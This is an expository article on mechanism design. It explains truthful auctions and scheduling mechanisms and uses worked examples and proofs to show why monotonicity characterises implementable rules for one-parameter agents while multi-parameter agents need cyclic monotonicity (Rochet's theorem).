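# Why multi-parameter mechanism design is harder than single-parameter design, and the open problem of characterising all truthful mechanisms

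## What is a truthful mechanism?

Mechanism design, a branch of economics and game theory, studies how to reach good joint decisions when the people or firms affected hold the relevant information privately and act in their own interest. A mechanism is a procedure that collects reports from these participants, called agents, then selects an outcome and sets payments. In an auction, for example, the seller may want each item to go to the bidder who values it most, but only the bidders know their values, and they will understate them if that lowers the price. A mechanism is truthful if no agent can ever gain by misreporting.

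The field began with William Vickrey's work on auctions in 1961. *Algorithmic Mechanism Design* (Nisan and Ronen, 2001) brought it into computer science with a focus on the internet, where computers belong to different owners who have no reason to follow a protocol that works against them. A simple condition describes all truthful mechanisms when each agent's private information is a single number, but nobody has a comparable description for several numbers except in a few special cases.

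### Agents, types and payments

There are n agents and a set A of possible outcomes. Agent i attaches a value $v_i(a)$, measured in money, to each outcome a, with costs counted as negative values. These values make up the agent's type, which only agent i knows. The set of agent i's possible types, its domain $V_i$, is public. For example, everyone may know that a bidder's values are never negative. If the mechanism selects outcome a and charges the agent $p_i$, the agent's utility is $v_i(a) - p_i$. This formula assumes that agents know their own values, that money can pass between them and the mechanism, and that they are neutral towards risk (Nisan 2014, *Algorithmic Mechanism Design*).

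A mechanism has two parts. The allocation rule f takes the reports of all n agents and selects an outcome, and the payment rule fixes what each agent pays. Write $v_{-i}$ for the reports of everyone except agent i. An honest report of the true type $v_i$ leads to some outcome $a = f(v_i, v_{-i})$ and costs the agent a payment p. A report of some other type $v_i'$ leads to an outcome $a' = f(v_i', v_{-i})$, which may be the same one, and costs a payment p′. The mechanism is truthful if, for every agent i, every $v_i$, every $v_i'$ and every $v_{-i}$,

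$$v_i(a) - p \;\ge\; v_i(a') - p'.$$

The left side is the agent's utility from reporting honestly, and the right side is its utility from lying. Both sides use the true values $v_i$, because a lie can change the outcome and the payment but not the agent's actual values. The inequality is weak, so some lies may do exactly as well as the truth. It must hold whatever the other agents report, so an agent does not need to guess what they will report.

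This is a demanding standard. Economists more often assume that types come from a probability distribution that everyone knows, and require only that honesty be best on average. Computer scientists tend to distrust such distributions and prefer a guarantee that holds in the worst case.

Payments make it possible to design useful truthful mechanisms. Nisan's textbook chapter *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* proves the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which covers rules without payments. If agents may rank the outcomes in any order and at least three outcomes can occur, the only rules that nobody can manipulate are dictatorships, in which one agent's favourite always wins.

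### The second-price auction

Suppose a seller has one item and three bidders, Ada, Ben and Cleo, who value it at 10, 7 and 4. If the seller gives the item free to the highest bidder, everyone has a reason to exaggerate. If the winner pays her own bid, bidders have a reason to understate their values. Ada gains nothing by bidding 10, but if she knew that Ben would bid 7, she could bid 7.01, win and gain 2.99.

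Vickrey's solution was to give the item to the highest bidder and charge the second-highest bid. If everyone bids honestly, Ada wins, pays 7 and has a utility of 3. Any other bid above 7 gives her the same result, because her own bid doesn't affect the price she pays. If she bids below 7, she loses the item and the gain of 3. Ben has a utility of zero when he bids honestly. A lower bid wouldn't change that, and to win he would have to outbid Ada and pay 10 for an item worth 7 to him, a loss of 3. Cleo would lose 6 by outbidding Ada.

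The same argument works for any rival bids. Let p be the highest bid among Ben's rivals. Ben gets the item at price p if he bids more than p, and otherwise gets nothing. He wants the item at that price exactly when p is below 7, which is also when a bid of 7 wins. If he bids 5, he misses a gain of 1 when p is 6, and if he bids 9, he pays 1 more than the item is worth to him when p is 8.

Some auctions, such as those that run over many rounds, do not ask for values outright. The revelation principle lets the theory focus on mechanisms that do. If every agent in a mechanism has a dominant strategy, meaning one that is best whatever the others do, then a truthful mechanism exists with the same outcomes and payments. It asks each agent for its type and then plays the agent's dominant strategy for it. According to the Nobel Prize's *Popular information*, Gibbard formulated the first version of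 the principle in 1973, and several researchers, including Myerson, later extended it to agents who hold probabilistic beliefs about one another. Indirect mechanisms, which do not ask for values outright, are still useful in practice, because asking a few well-chosen questions can take far less communication than having agents report every value.

### Menus and the taxation principle

Every truthful mechanism treats each agent the way this auction treats Ben. Once the others have reported, he faces a price list, "nothing for 0, the item for p", and the mechanism gives him the entry that is best for him at his reported value. For a fixed agent i and fixed reports $v_{-i}$ of the others, the general result follows in two steps.

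If two of an agent's possible reports lead to the same outcome, a truthful mechanism must charge the same price for both. Otherwise, an agent whose true type is the more expensive report would submit the other one and get the same outcome for less. Each outcome $a$ that the agent can bring about therefore has a single price $p_a$, which may depend on $v_{-i}$ but not on the agent's own report. An honest report must also lead to an outcome that maximises $v_i(a) - p_a$ among those the agent can bring about, because otherwise the agent would gain by making a different report.

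Conversely, any mechanism with both properties is truthful, because lying can only get the agent a different entry from the same list, and telling the truth already gets it the best one.

This is the taxation principle, and the list of outcomes and prices is the agent's menu. Ron, Thomas and colleagues (2024), in *Communication Separations for Truthful Auctions*, trace the idea back at least to Hammond in 1979 and the name to Guesnerie. The agent need not be shown the menu, since the two rules determine it. An outcome that no report of the agent can bring about has an infinite price. In the example, the item's price is 7 on Ada's menu and 10 on Ben's and Cleo's.

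With a single agent, any fixed price list gives a truthful mechanism, by the taxation principle. With several agents, the selected outcome must be the most profitable one on every agent's menu at once (Dobzinski 2016, *Computational Efficiency Requires Simple Taxation*). A price of 5 for both Ada and Ben would violate this condition if both valued the single item at more than 5, because both would want it and only one could get it.

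### The VCG mechanism

There is one goal that a truthful mechanism can always reach, which is the highest total value, $\sum_j v_j(a)$. Economists call this total the social welfare. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, or VCG, selects an outcome a* that maximises the sum of the reported values, and charges agent i

$$p_i = \max_{b \in A} \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a^*).$$

The first sum is the highest total value the other agents could have had if the mechanism had ignored agent i. The second is their total value at the outcome it selected. Agent i pays the difference, which is the loss it causes the others. In the auction above, Ben and Cleo could have had a total value of 7 without Ada and have 0 with her, so she pays 7. The second-price auction is VCG for a single item.

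In an example from Nisan's survey, two bidders compete for two identical items, and each values one item at 1.9 and both together at 3.1. Giving each bidder one item yields a total value of 3.8, while giving both items to one bidder yields only 3.1, so the mechanism splits them. The second bidder would get a value of 3.1 if the first were absent but gets 1.9 when the first is present, so the first pays the difference of 1.2 and keeps a utility of 0.7. The second bidder's payment and utility are the same.

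On each menu, one item costs 1.2 and the pair costs 3.1. These prices match Dobzinski's general formula for VCG with two bidders, in which a bundle costs the other bidder's value for everything minus its value for what would be left. If a bidder reports a value of 1 for a single item instead of 1.9, the split appears to be worth 2.9, less than 3.1, so the mechanism gives both items to one bidder. The bidder who lied gets either nothing or the pair at a price of 3.1, and has a utility of zero either way.

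To see why honesty is always best, subtract the payment from the agent's value:

$$v_i(a^*) - p_i = \Big[ v_i(a^*) + \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(a^*) \Big] - \max_{b \in A} \sum_{j \ne i} v_j(b).$$

The last term does not depend on agent i's report, so the agent can influence only the bracket. The bracket is the total value of the outcome, computed with the agent's true values and the others' reports. If agent i reports honestly, the mechanism maximises exactly this quantity, so no lie can increase it. The argument does not use the size or shape of the type, so it holds whether $v_i$ is one number or a thousand independent numbers.

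VCG does need the exact maximum, which can be very hard to compute. Suppose that in the same example, to save computation, the mechanism rounds all values down to whole numbers, 1 for one item and 3 for two, before it looks for the best allocation, and then computes VCG payments from the unrounded reports. If both bidders report honestly, one of them gets both items and pays 3.1, so neither gains anything. A bidder who instead reports 3 for one item and 3 for two gets one item, pays 1.2 and gains 0.7. According to Nisan, nearly every approximation algorithm causes the same problem when combined with VCG payments.

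### Auctions and scheduling

Most of the examples and hard problems come from two settings. The first is the combinatorial auction, in which a seller has m different items and n bidders. Bidder i has a value $v_i(S)$ for every bundle S of items. The empty bundle has value zero, and adding items never lowers a bundle's value. An outcome assigns each item to at most one bidder. The usual goal is to maximise the bidders' total value for the bundles they receive.

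The second setting is Nisan and Ronen's test case. A mechanism must distribute m tasks among n machines, each with a selfish owner, and machine i needs time $t_{ij}$ for task j. The machines are "unrelated": one may be faster at the first task and another at the second. Machine i's type is its row of times $(t_{i1}, \dots, t_{im})$. Since work is a burden, the mechanism pays the machines instead of charging them, and a machine's utility is its payment minus the total time of its tasks. The goal is to minimise the makespan, the time at which the last machine finishes.

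In this setting, VCG gives each task to the machine that reports the shortest time for it and pays that machine an amount equal to the second-shortest reported time. If two machines need 2 and 5 hours for a task, the first gets the task and a payment of 5, which leaves it a utility of 3.

"One number" and "several numbers" refer to the agent's type, and the auction and scheduling settings each have both versions. In the auction, a bidder who wants one particular bundle, which is publicly known, has a single private number, the value of that bundle. An additive bidder, who values a set at the sum of the values of its items, has m private numbers (Goldner 2023, *Welfare Maximization in Multidimensional Settings*). An unrestricted bidder has $2^m - 1$, one for every non-empty bundle, which is 1,023 for ten items. In scheduling, the one-number version has "related" machines, where task sizes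 are public and each machine's speed is its only private number. Unrelated machines have m private numbers each. The count is only a rough guide, because several numbers can be encoded in one, as Babaioff, Dobzinski and Ron (2023) point out in *On the Computational Complexity of Mechanism Design in Single-Crossing Settings*. A precise definition therefore has to say how types and outcomes are ordered.

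### Goals other than total value

VCG maximises only total value. A seller may care about revenue, and VCG can raise very little. If Ada were the only bidder, she would get the item for free, because her presence would not reduce anyone else's value. In scheduling, VCG minimises the sum of all working times, so it can give every task to one slightly faster machine, with a makespan up to n times the shortest possible. In *Tight bounds for fractional and randomized truthful scheduling*, Anastasiadis, Christodoulou and colleagues (2026) attribute the difficulty of truthful scheduling to the many dimensions of each machine's private input and to the aim of minimising a maximum, where VCG optimises a sum. A designer may also want fairness. Even a designer who wants the highest total value may have to settle for a rule that a computer can carry out in reasonable time.

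All these designers need allocation rules other than VCG's. An allocation rule is implementable if some payment rule makes the resulting mechanism truthful, and not every rule is. Awarding an item to the lowest bidder is not implementable, since any menu price that attracts a bidder with a value of 4 also attracts one with a value of 10. The rule that minimises makespan on unrelated machines is not implementable either, as Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Kovács (2023) note in *A proof of the Nisan-Ronen conjecture*. The taxation principle is easy to apply when the prices are known, but a designer usually has only an attractive allocation rule and has to find out whether any prices could support it.

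## Why is monotonicity enough when each agent has one private number?

For an agent with one private number, there is a simple test for whether supporting prices exist. Fix the reports of all the other agents, and let v be the agent's value for one unit of whatever the mechanism hands out. An agent that reports v receives a share x(v) and makes a payment p(v). If the report is honest, its utility is

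$$u(v) = v\,x(v) - p(v).$$

The share can be a number of units, a fraction of a divisible good or a probability of winning. When a seller has one item, the share is 1 for the winner and 0 for everyone else.

### Myerson's lemma

An allocation rule is implementable exactly when it is monotone, meaning that an agent's share never falls when the agent raises its report and the others keep theirs. If types start at zero, the payments must then be

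$$p(v) = v\,x(v) - \int_0^v x(z)\,dz + c,$$

where c may depend on the others' reports but not on the agent's own. If an agent with a value of zero pays nothing, c is zero.

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, proved the lemma for the sale of a single object while deriving the auction with the highest expected revenue. His bidders hold probabilistic beliefs about one another, so his x is a bidder's chance of winning averaged over the others' possible values. Archer and Tardos (2001), in *Truthful Mechanisms for One-Parameter Agents*, proved the version for dominant strategies, which holds separately for each set of reports the others might make.

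To prove the first half, suppose that a mechanism is truthful and take two possible types v < w. Neither may gain by posing as the other:

$$v\,x(v) - p(v) \ge v\,x(w) - p(w), \qquad w\,x(w) - p(w) \ge w\,x(v) - p(v).$$

Adding the two inequalities cancels the payments and leaves

$$(w - v)\,\big(x(w) - x(v)\big) \ge 0.$$

Since w is larger than v, x(w) cannot be smaller than x(v), so the rule is monotone.

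The same two inequalities also determine the payments. In terms of utility they become

$$(w - v)\,x(v) \;\le\; u(w) - u(v) \;\le\; (w - v)\,x(w).$$

As the agent's value rises from v to w, its utility grows at an average rate between x(v) and x(w). If we divide the range from 0 to v into smaller and smaller steps, the lower and upper bounds on the total growth converge to the area under x, so $u(v) = u(0) + \int_0^v x(z)\,dz$. Substituting $v\,x(v) - p(v)$ for u(v) gives the payment formula, with $c = -u(0)$.

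For the converse, suppose that x is monotone and the payments follow the formula. If type v reports a higher number w, it gets the share x(w) at the price p(w). Each unit is worth w − v less to it than to type w, so its utility is $u(w) - (w-v)\,x(w)$. Compared with honesty, the lie costs it

$$(w - v)\,x(w) - \int_v^w x(z)\,dz.$$

This is never negative, because x(z) is at most x(w) everywhere between v and w. If w is lower than v, lying lowers the agent's utility by $\int_w^v x(z)\,dz - (v-w)\,x(w)$, which is also never negative, because x(z) is at least x(w) everywhere between w and v. The agent therefore never gains by lying.

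We can also see this result in the agent's menu. An entry with share a and price q is worth $av - q$ to the agent, a straight line in v with slope a. An honest agent always gets its best entry, so its utility at v is the highest value any of these lines takes there. The resulting curve is convex, meaning that its slope never decreases, and its slope at v is the share x(v). The lecture *Mechanism design* (Koutsoupias, 2024) states the lemma in this form: a mechanism is truthful if and only if the utility is a convex function of the value and the share is its derivative.

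The allocation rule determines the payments except for c. Myerson concluded that two auctions bring the seller the same expected revenue if they give the object to the same bidder in every case and leave each bidder's lowest type equally well off, however different their payment rules look. Economists call this revenue equivalence.

### Two allocation rules

Suppose a seller treats very high bids as mistakes and lets one bidder win only with a bid between 5 and 10. The bidder then wins with a value of 7 and loses with a value of 12. By the taxation principle, the menu has one price for winning and one for losing. A bidder with a value of 7 will bid truthfully only if winning costs at most 7 more than losing. A bidder with a value of 12 will bid truthfully, rather than bid 7, only if winning costs at least 12 more than losing. No prices satisfy both conditions, so the rule is not implementable.

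A rule that gives a bidder nothing at values below 4, half of a divisible good from 4 to 10, and all of it above 10 is monotone. For a bidder with a value of 12, the area under x from 0 to 12 is 6 × ½ + 2 × 1 = 5, so the payment is 12 − 5 = 7.

The menu is "half for 2, everything for 7". Each half is priced using the lowest value at which the bidder gets it, so the first costs 4 × ½ = 2 and the second costs 10 × ½ = 5. A bidder with a value of 12 gets a utility of 5 by reporting honestly and would get 6 − 2 = 4 by reporting 8. A bidder with a value of 8 gets 2 by reporting honestly and would get 8 − 7 = 1 by reporting 12. A bidder with a value of 10 gets 3 from either option. In a second-price auction, the bidder's share jumps from 0 to 1 at the highest rival bid, so the formula gives that bid as the price.

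When agents have costs instead of values, the monotonicity condition is reversed, so an agent must not get more work by reporting a higher cost per unit. Suppose a machine gets two units of work if it reports a cost per unit below 3, one unit between 3 and 5, and none above 5. A machine with a cost of 2 per unit receives 5 for the first unit and 3 for the second. Each payment is the highest cost the machine could have reported and still got that unit. The machine receives 8 in total for work that costs it 4.

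Payments can make participation worthwhile for every agent only if the area under each agent's work curve, over all reports from zero upward, is finite. Archer and Tardos describe a network in which each link privately knows its capacity and incurs a cost proportional to its congestion. Sending the largest possible flow is implementable, but the areas are infinite, so honest links can end up with a loss. Ignoring links with very small capacity removes this problem but slightly reduces the flow.

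### Why "one number" is a poor definition

Suppose a bidder values two items at 0.27 and 0.81. Alternating the digits encodes both values in one number, 0.2871, from which anyone can recover them. The bidder now has a single private number, but the lemma does not apply because the order of these codes has no economic meaning. For example, 0.3000 is higher than 0.2871, but it encodes the values 0.30 and 0.00, so a bidder with the higher code does not want the second item. Nisan notes that formal models of communication need a technical condition to exclude such encodings.

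A simple test can also be enough when a bidder has two private numbers. Suppose a bidder wants at least k identical items, gets nothing from fewer, and privately knows both k and its value. Nisan shows that a simple test for truthfulness still works if winners get exactly the quantity they asked for and losers pay nothing. A winning bid must still win if the bidder offers more money or asks for fewer items, and a winner must pay the smallest amount with which it would have won. The bidder cannot gain by asking for fewer items, which would be useless to it, or for more, which is never cheaper. The argument fails if bidders may have two such demands at different quantities.

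What the lemma needs is an order. Babaioff and colleagues use the single-crossing condition, which economists also call the Spence–Mirrlees condition after its use by Mirrlees in 1971 for taxation and by Spence in 1973 for job-market signals. A domain is single-crossing if there is an order of the types and an order of the outcomes such that, for every higher type v′ and lower type v, and every higher outcome a′ and lower outcome a,

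$$v'(a') - v'(a) \;\ge\; v(a') - v(a).$$

Moving from an outcome a to a higher outcome a′ is worth at least as much to a higher type as to a lower one, so if some type strictly prefers a′ to a at given prices, every higher type does too.

An agent's values need not be proportional to its type. Suppose an agent of type t ≥ 1 values one outcome at t², another at √t and all others at zero. The differences √t − 0 and t² − √t both increase with t, so the domain is single-crossing. *A Sufficient Condition for Truthfulness with Single Parameter Agents* (Andelman and Mansour, 2006) gives a related condition for values that are continuous functions of a one-dimensional type.

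For given orders of types and outcomes, Babaioff and colleagues show that every monotone rule is implementable if and only if the domain is single-crossing. Let $a_1, a_2, \dots$ be the outcomes the rule selects, from lowest to highest. The price of moving up one step is the smallest amount that this step is worth to any type that receives the higher outcome:

$$P(a_j) - P(a_{j-1}) = \inf\{\, v(a_j) - v(a_{j-1}) : f(v) = a_j \,\}.$$

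In the example with half of a divisible good, this gives prices of 2 for the first step and 5 for the second. To see why the prices work, suppose the rule assigns $a_k$ to a type $t$. Any type that receives an outcome below $a_k$ is lower than $t$, so by single crossing each step up to $a_k$ is worth at least its price to $t$. Any type that receives an outcome above $a_k$ is higher than $t$, so no further step is worth more than its price to $t$. The profit of $t$ therefore does not fall on the steps up to $a_k$ and does not rise after them, so $t$ can do no better than $a_k$.

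Conversely, suppose the inequality fails for some v′ above v and a′ above a. The rule that assigns a′ to all types above v and a to the rest is monotone, but no price makes it truthful. Type v′ accepts a′ only if the extra price is at most v′(a′) − v′(a), and type v stays with a only if the extra price is at least v(a′) − v(a), which is larger.

On a single-crossing domain, an implementable rule can violate monotonicity only by giving a lower type a higher outcome than a higher type when both value the difference between the two outcomes equally. Such violations are harmless because, given the payments, neither type cares which of the two outcomes it gets.

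### Searching for monotone algorithms

Given the lemma, the designer only has to find a good allocation algorithm that is monotone, because the payments then follow from the formula. Nisan warns that most interesting algorithmic ideas break monotonicity, even though it seems natural that a higher bid should help a bidder.

His example is an auction of 12 identical items. Three bidders each offer 7 for 4 items, and four bidders each offer 5.9 for 3 items. To save computation, the algorithm rounds every bid down to a multiple of one seventh of the highest bid, then finds the best allocation for the rounded bids. Tying the unit to the highest bid keeps the error proportional to the amounts at stake. Here the unit is 1, so after rounding the first group is worth 21 and the second is worth 20, and the first group wins.

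Now one member of the first group raises her bid to 7.1. The unit grows to about 1.014, so the other two bids of 7 fall just short of seven units and round down to six. The first group is now worth 7 + 6 + 6 = 19 units and the second is still worth 20, so raising her bid makes her lose.

Briest, Krysta and Vöcking fixed this problem, as Nisan explains. Their mechanism runs the algorithm with every power of two as the unit and keeps the allocation with the highest rounded value. The set of units no longer depends on the bids, because very large and very small units can never produce the best allocation. Picking the best of several monotone algorithms can destroy monotonicity, but not here, because a bidder's value affects the quality of an allocation only if the bidder wins in it. The mechanism gets within any chosen percentage of the highest total value in polynomial time, meaning that its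 running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size.

Computing the payments can also be a problem, because the integral depends on what the agent would have received after every lower report. A website that auctions advertising space and charges per click can't know how many clicks an advertisement would have attracted if the site had shown it less often. *Truthful Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation* (Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins, 2010) solves this with randomness. Its mechanism runs the monotone rule only once. With a small probability, it replaces an agent's bid with a random lower one before running the rule, and then pays that agent a large rebate. The probabilities make the expected payment match the formula, so honesty maximises an agent's expected utility, and an honest agent never loses money, whatever the random outcome. However, payments vary a lot,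 and they vary more when the mechanism changes the original rule less.

### Scheduling on related machines

The lemma is useful to a designer scheduling tasks on related machines, where machine i's only private number is its speed $s_i$. The machine's cost is its running time, which is $1/s_i$ hours per unit of work, so a task of size 6 takes 3 hours on a machine of speed 2. Monotonicity requires that a machine that reports a higher speed get at least as much total work as before.

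Archer and Tardos show that the exact minimum makespan is implementable. Their rule picks an optimal schedule, breaking ties in favour of the one that gives the least work to machine 1, then to machine 2, and so on. Suppose a machine claims to be slower than before. If it could still finish its old tasks within the old makespan, the old schedule remains optimal and no new schedule becomes optimal, so the rule keeps the old one. Otherwise the machine would finish last under the old schedule, and its finishing time there is an upper limit on the new makespan. The machine's new work must fit into that time at the same claimed speed, so it cannot exceed the old work.

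On unrelated machines, by contrast, no deterministic truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below n, even with unlimited computing time, as Wang, Xu and Zhang (2026) recount in *Tight Analysis of Randomized Truthful Scheduling*.

Some goals on related machines conflict with monotonicity. One is minimising a weighted sum of the tasks' completion times. Archer and Tardos give an example with a small, important task and a slightly larger, unimportant one. The best schedule gives the important task to the faster machine, but a truthful mechanism has to give the faster machine more work. No truthful mechanism can guarantee a ratio below 2/√3, or about 1.15, even with only two tasks and two machines. If all weights are equal, a truthful mechanism can find the optimum quickly.

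Finding the minimum makespan is NP-hard, so a fast exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. If incentives didn't matter, a designer could use a polynomial-time approximation scheme (PTAS), a family of fast algorithms that come within a factor 1 + ε of the optimum for any chosen ε > 0. The standard schemes are not monotone, and neither is the simplest method, which takes the tasks from largest to smallest and places each where it will finish first. With tasks of sizes 2, 1.1 and 1.1 and two machines of almost equal speed, this method gives the large task to the faster machine and both small tasks to the slower one. The slower machine therefore gets 2.2 units of work, but it would get only 2 if it claimed to be the faster one.

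Archer and Tardos restored monotonicity with randomness. Their algorithm first divides the work as if tasks could be split, then assigns each split task whole to one of the machines sharing it, with probability equal to that machine's share. Each machine's expected work equals its fractional work, which falls when the machine claims to be slower. Each machine gets at most two extra tasks, so the makespan is at most three times the optimum. The randomness only makes the expected work monotone and doesn't improve the schedule.

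Christodoulou and Kovács (2009), in *A deterministic truthful PTAS for scheduling related machines*, trace the later improvements. Others reduced the approximation ratio for randomised mechanisms from 3 to 2, and in 2008 Dhangwatnotai, Dobzinski, Dughmi and Roughgarden reached 1 + ε with a mechanism that is truthful in expectation. Truthfulness in expectation assumes that a machine's owner is indifferent between a sure payment of 1 and a one-in-a-million chance of a million, so a deterministic mechanism was still desirable. The ratio for deterministic mechanisms had fallen from 5 to 3 and then to 2.8.

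Christodoulou and Kovács closed the gap with a deterministic truthful PTAS. Ordinary schemes save time by treating tasks of similar size as identical and very small tasks as if they could be divided freely. Both shortcuts create small errors in a machine's workload, and even a tiny error in the wrong direction breaks monotonicity. The new scheme keeps the exact sizes of the larger tasks and assigns similar ones in a fixed order. It also rounds the speeds to powers of 1 + ε, so that any change in speed that matters is much larger than the errors from the small tasks.

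Epstein, Levin and van Stee (2012), in *A unified approach to truthful scheduling on related machines*, gave a simpler method that avoids rounding. They define a restricted set of schedules that does not depend on the machines' speeds, prove that it always contains a nearly optimal schedule, and find the best schedule in it. Their method also works for other goals, such as maximising the load of the least busy machine, and it computes the payments in polynomial time. For makespan on related machines, requiring truthfulness therefore sacrifices essentially nothing in the quality of the schedule or the ability to compute it quickly.

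### A gap between fast algorithms and fast truthful mechanisms

In every single-crossing problem that researchers had studied, the best fast truthful mechanism did as well as the best fast algorithm. In 2023 Babaioff, Dobzinski and Ron constructed the first exception. It relies on a search problem, such as factoring whole numbers, in which every instance has a solution that is easy to check but, as far as anyone knows, hard to find.

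Two bidders, Alice and Bob, compete for a huge number of identical items. Each bidder's type is an index that points to an instance of the search problem, and a higher index means a higher value for every additional item. If Bob has the higher index, the total value is highest when Alice gets one item and Bob gets the rest. If the indices are equal, the total value is almost the same however the items are split, but Alice gets a small bonus when the number of her items, written in binary, encodes a solution to the instance. Finding the allocation with the highest total value then requires solving the instance.

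The objective gives 2 points to any allocation with the highest total value, 1 point to giving Bob everything when the indices are equal, and 0 points to everything else. VCG always gets 2 points, but slowly. A fast algorithm can always get at least 1 point by giving Bob everything whenever the indices are equal.

This shortcut violates monotonicity. Suppose Bob's index is 8. If Alice reports 7, she must get one item, since any other allocation scores 0. If she reports 8, the shortcut gives her nothing, although the first item is worth more to her at 8 than at 7. No prices can make truthful reporting optimal for her under that rule. A similar argument about Bob applies when both have the lowest index. A truthful mechanism that never scores 0 must therefore solve the search problem whenever the indices are equal. If the problem is as hard as it seems, no fast truthful mechanism can guarantee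 any positive fraction of the best score, although a fast algorithm that isn't truthful guarantees half.

Nobody would choose this objective in practice, and the same paper shows why a natural objective would have been hard to find. For maximising total value, Babaioff, Dobzinski and Ron give a deterministic truthful mechanism that works for every auction of identical items in which each bidder has a finite single-crossing domain. It gets within a factor 1 − ε of the optimum, in time polynomial in the input size and 1/ε. Again, a higher bid can change the rounding unit, so the mechanism adds a bonus to the rounded values of the bidder with the highest value. The bonus grows with the number of items that bidder receives, and is large enough that a bidder who coarsens the rounding by bidding more still gets at least as many items. The mechanism also rounds the value of each additional item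 instead of the total, because rounding the totals can destroy the single-crossing property.

They left open whether total value leads to a gap in some other single-crossing domain. Their first candidate is the combinatorial auction. They ask whether a fast deterministic truthful mechanism can get within a factor of order √m of the highest total value when the bidders are single-crossing.

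## What replaces monotonicity when an agent has several private numbers?

Myerson's lemma depends on ranking bidders' values from low to high, and two lists of numbers usually can't be ranked this way. For example, a bidder who values two items at 3 and 1 ranks neither above nor below one who values them at 1 and 3.

An honest bidder may lose an item even when all her values rise. Suppose an additive bidder faces the menu "item 1 for 1, item 2 for 1, both for 5". If she values the items at 2 and 1.5, her best choice is item 1, with a utility of 1. If she values them at 3 and 10, her best choice is item 2 alone, which gives her 9, while both items give her 8. The mechanism is truthful because she always gets her best option from a fixed menu, but a test that checked monotonicity separately for each item would wrongly reject it.

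The test that replaces monotonicity compares whole outcomes. As before, we fix the other agents' reports, so the rule f turns one agent's report into an outcome.

### Weak monotonicity

Take two types v and w. Let a be the outcome the rule selects for v and b the outcome it selects for w, with prices $p_a$ and $p_b$. Neither type may gain by posing as the other:

$$v(a) - p_a \ge v(b) - p_b, \qquad w(b) - p_b \ge w(a) - p_a.$$

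Adding the two inequalities cancels the prices and leaves

$$w(b) - w(a) \;\ge\; v(b) - v(a).$$

When an agent has several private numbers, weak monotonicity replaces monotonicity. If changing the agent's report from v to w moves the outcome from a to b, then that move must be worth at least as much under w as under v.

For an additive bidder with shares $x(v) = (x_1(v), \dots, x_m(v))$ of the m items, the condition becomes

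$$(w - v)\cdot\big(x(w) - x(v)\big) \ge 0,$$

where the dot means multiplying item by item and adding up. In the example above, the values rise by 1 and 8.5 while the bidder loses item 1 and gains item 2, so the sum is −1 + 8.5 = 7.5 and the rule passes. With a single item, the condition is the one in Myerson's lemma.

Checking weak monotonicity is often enough to show that a rule is not implementable. Suppose a designer always picks the schedule with the shortest makespan for two unrelated machines, and the second machine needs 10 hours for task 1 and 4 hours for task 2. If the first machine reports 1 and 2.9 hours, it gets both tasks and finishes after 3.9 hours, because sharing the tasks would take 4. If it reports 2 and 2.8 hours, doing both would take 4.8, so the second machine gets task 2. The first machine loses task 2 even though it reported a shorter time for it. To make honesty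 optimal for both types, the extra payment for task 2 would have to be at least 2.9 and at most 2.8.

### Longer cycles of reports

A rule can pass this test for every pair of types even when no prices make it truthful. Suppose an agent has three possible types, r, s and t, and values the outcomes a, b and c as follows, depending on its type:

| Type | Value of a | Value of b | Value of c | Outcome selected |
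|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | 1 | 2 | 0 | a |
| s | 0 | 1 | 2 | b |
| t | 2 | 0 | 1 | c |

Moving from a to b is worth 1 to both r and s, so this pair passes with equality. Moving from b to c is worth 1 to both s and t, and moving from c to a is worth 1 to both t and r, so the other pairs do too.

Type r gets a but values b at 1 more, so truthfulness requires b to cost at least 1 more than a. Type s gets b but values c at 1 more, so c must cost at least 1 more than b. Type t gets c but values a at 1 more, so a must cost at least 1 more than c. Together, these conditions form a cycle that would require a to cost at least 3 more than itself, so no prices make this rule truthful.

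The general condition comes from adding the incentive inequalities around a cycle of any length. Take types $v^1, \dots, v^k$ to which the rule assigns the outcomes $a_1, \dots, a_k$, and let $a_{k+1}$ mean $a_1$. Type $v^i$ must not gain by posing as the next type in the cycle. When we add these k inequalities, each price appears once on each side and cancels, which leaves

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big[\, v^i(a_i) - v^i(a_{i+1}) \,\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

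The replacement is cyclic monotonicity, which must hold for every finite cycle of types. Requiring it only for cycles of length two gives weak monotonicity. In the example, each of the three terms is −1, so the sum is −3.

### Rochet's theorem

Every implementable rule is cyclically monotone, by the argument just given. Jean-Charles Rochet proved the converse in 1987, showing that every cyclically monotone rule has a payment rule that makes it truthful. The theorem holds for every domain, with finitely or infinitely many outcomes.

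The prices come from a shortest-path problem. For two outcomes a and b that the rule selects, let

$$\ell(a,b) = \inf\{\, v(b) - v(a) : f(v) = b \,\}.$$

The quantity $\ell(a,b)$ is the least extra value that $b$ has over $a$ among the types that should get $b$, so the price of $b$ can exceed the price of $a$ by at most this amount. A mechanism is truthful exactly when $p_b \le p_a + \ell(a,b)$ for every pair of outcomes.

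The outcomes can be pictured as towns, with ℓ(a, b) as the length of a one-way road from a to b. We give one starting town a price of zero and set the price of every other outcome to the length of the shortest route to it from there. These prices satisfy all the inequalities, because the shortest route to b cannot be longer than the shortest route to a followed by the road from a to b.

The only difficulty is that roads can have negative lengths. If the lengths around a loop add up to less than zero, every extra lap makes a route shorter, so no shortest route exists. Cyclic monotonicity rules out exactly these loops.

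In the example, the roads from a to c, from c to b and from b to a each have length −1, so a lap has length −3. If type t valued c at 5 instead of 1, the road from a to c would have length 3, and the lap would have length 3 − 1 − 1 = 1. The shortest routes from a would then give prices of 0 for a, 1 for b and 3 for c. At these prices, r, s and t would have utilities of 1, 0 and 2, and none could do better with another outcome.

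A price of 2.5 for c would also work, since the domain has only three types and leaves some slack. If straight segments inside the domain connect all its types, the slack disappears. As Ashlagi, Braverman and colleagues show in *Monotonicity and Implementability* (2010), the allocation rule then determines the agent's utility up to a constant, as it does in Myerson's lemma. Babaioff, Kleinberg and Slivkins (2013), in *Multi-parameter Mechanisms with Implicit Payment Computation*, state the payment for domains in which every type can be scaled down to zero:

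$$p(v) = v(f(v)) - \int_0^1 v\big(f(zv)\big)\,dz.$$

Here zv is the type v with all its values multiplied by z, and the zero type pays nothing. The formula applies Myerson's payment along the straight line from zero to v.

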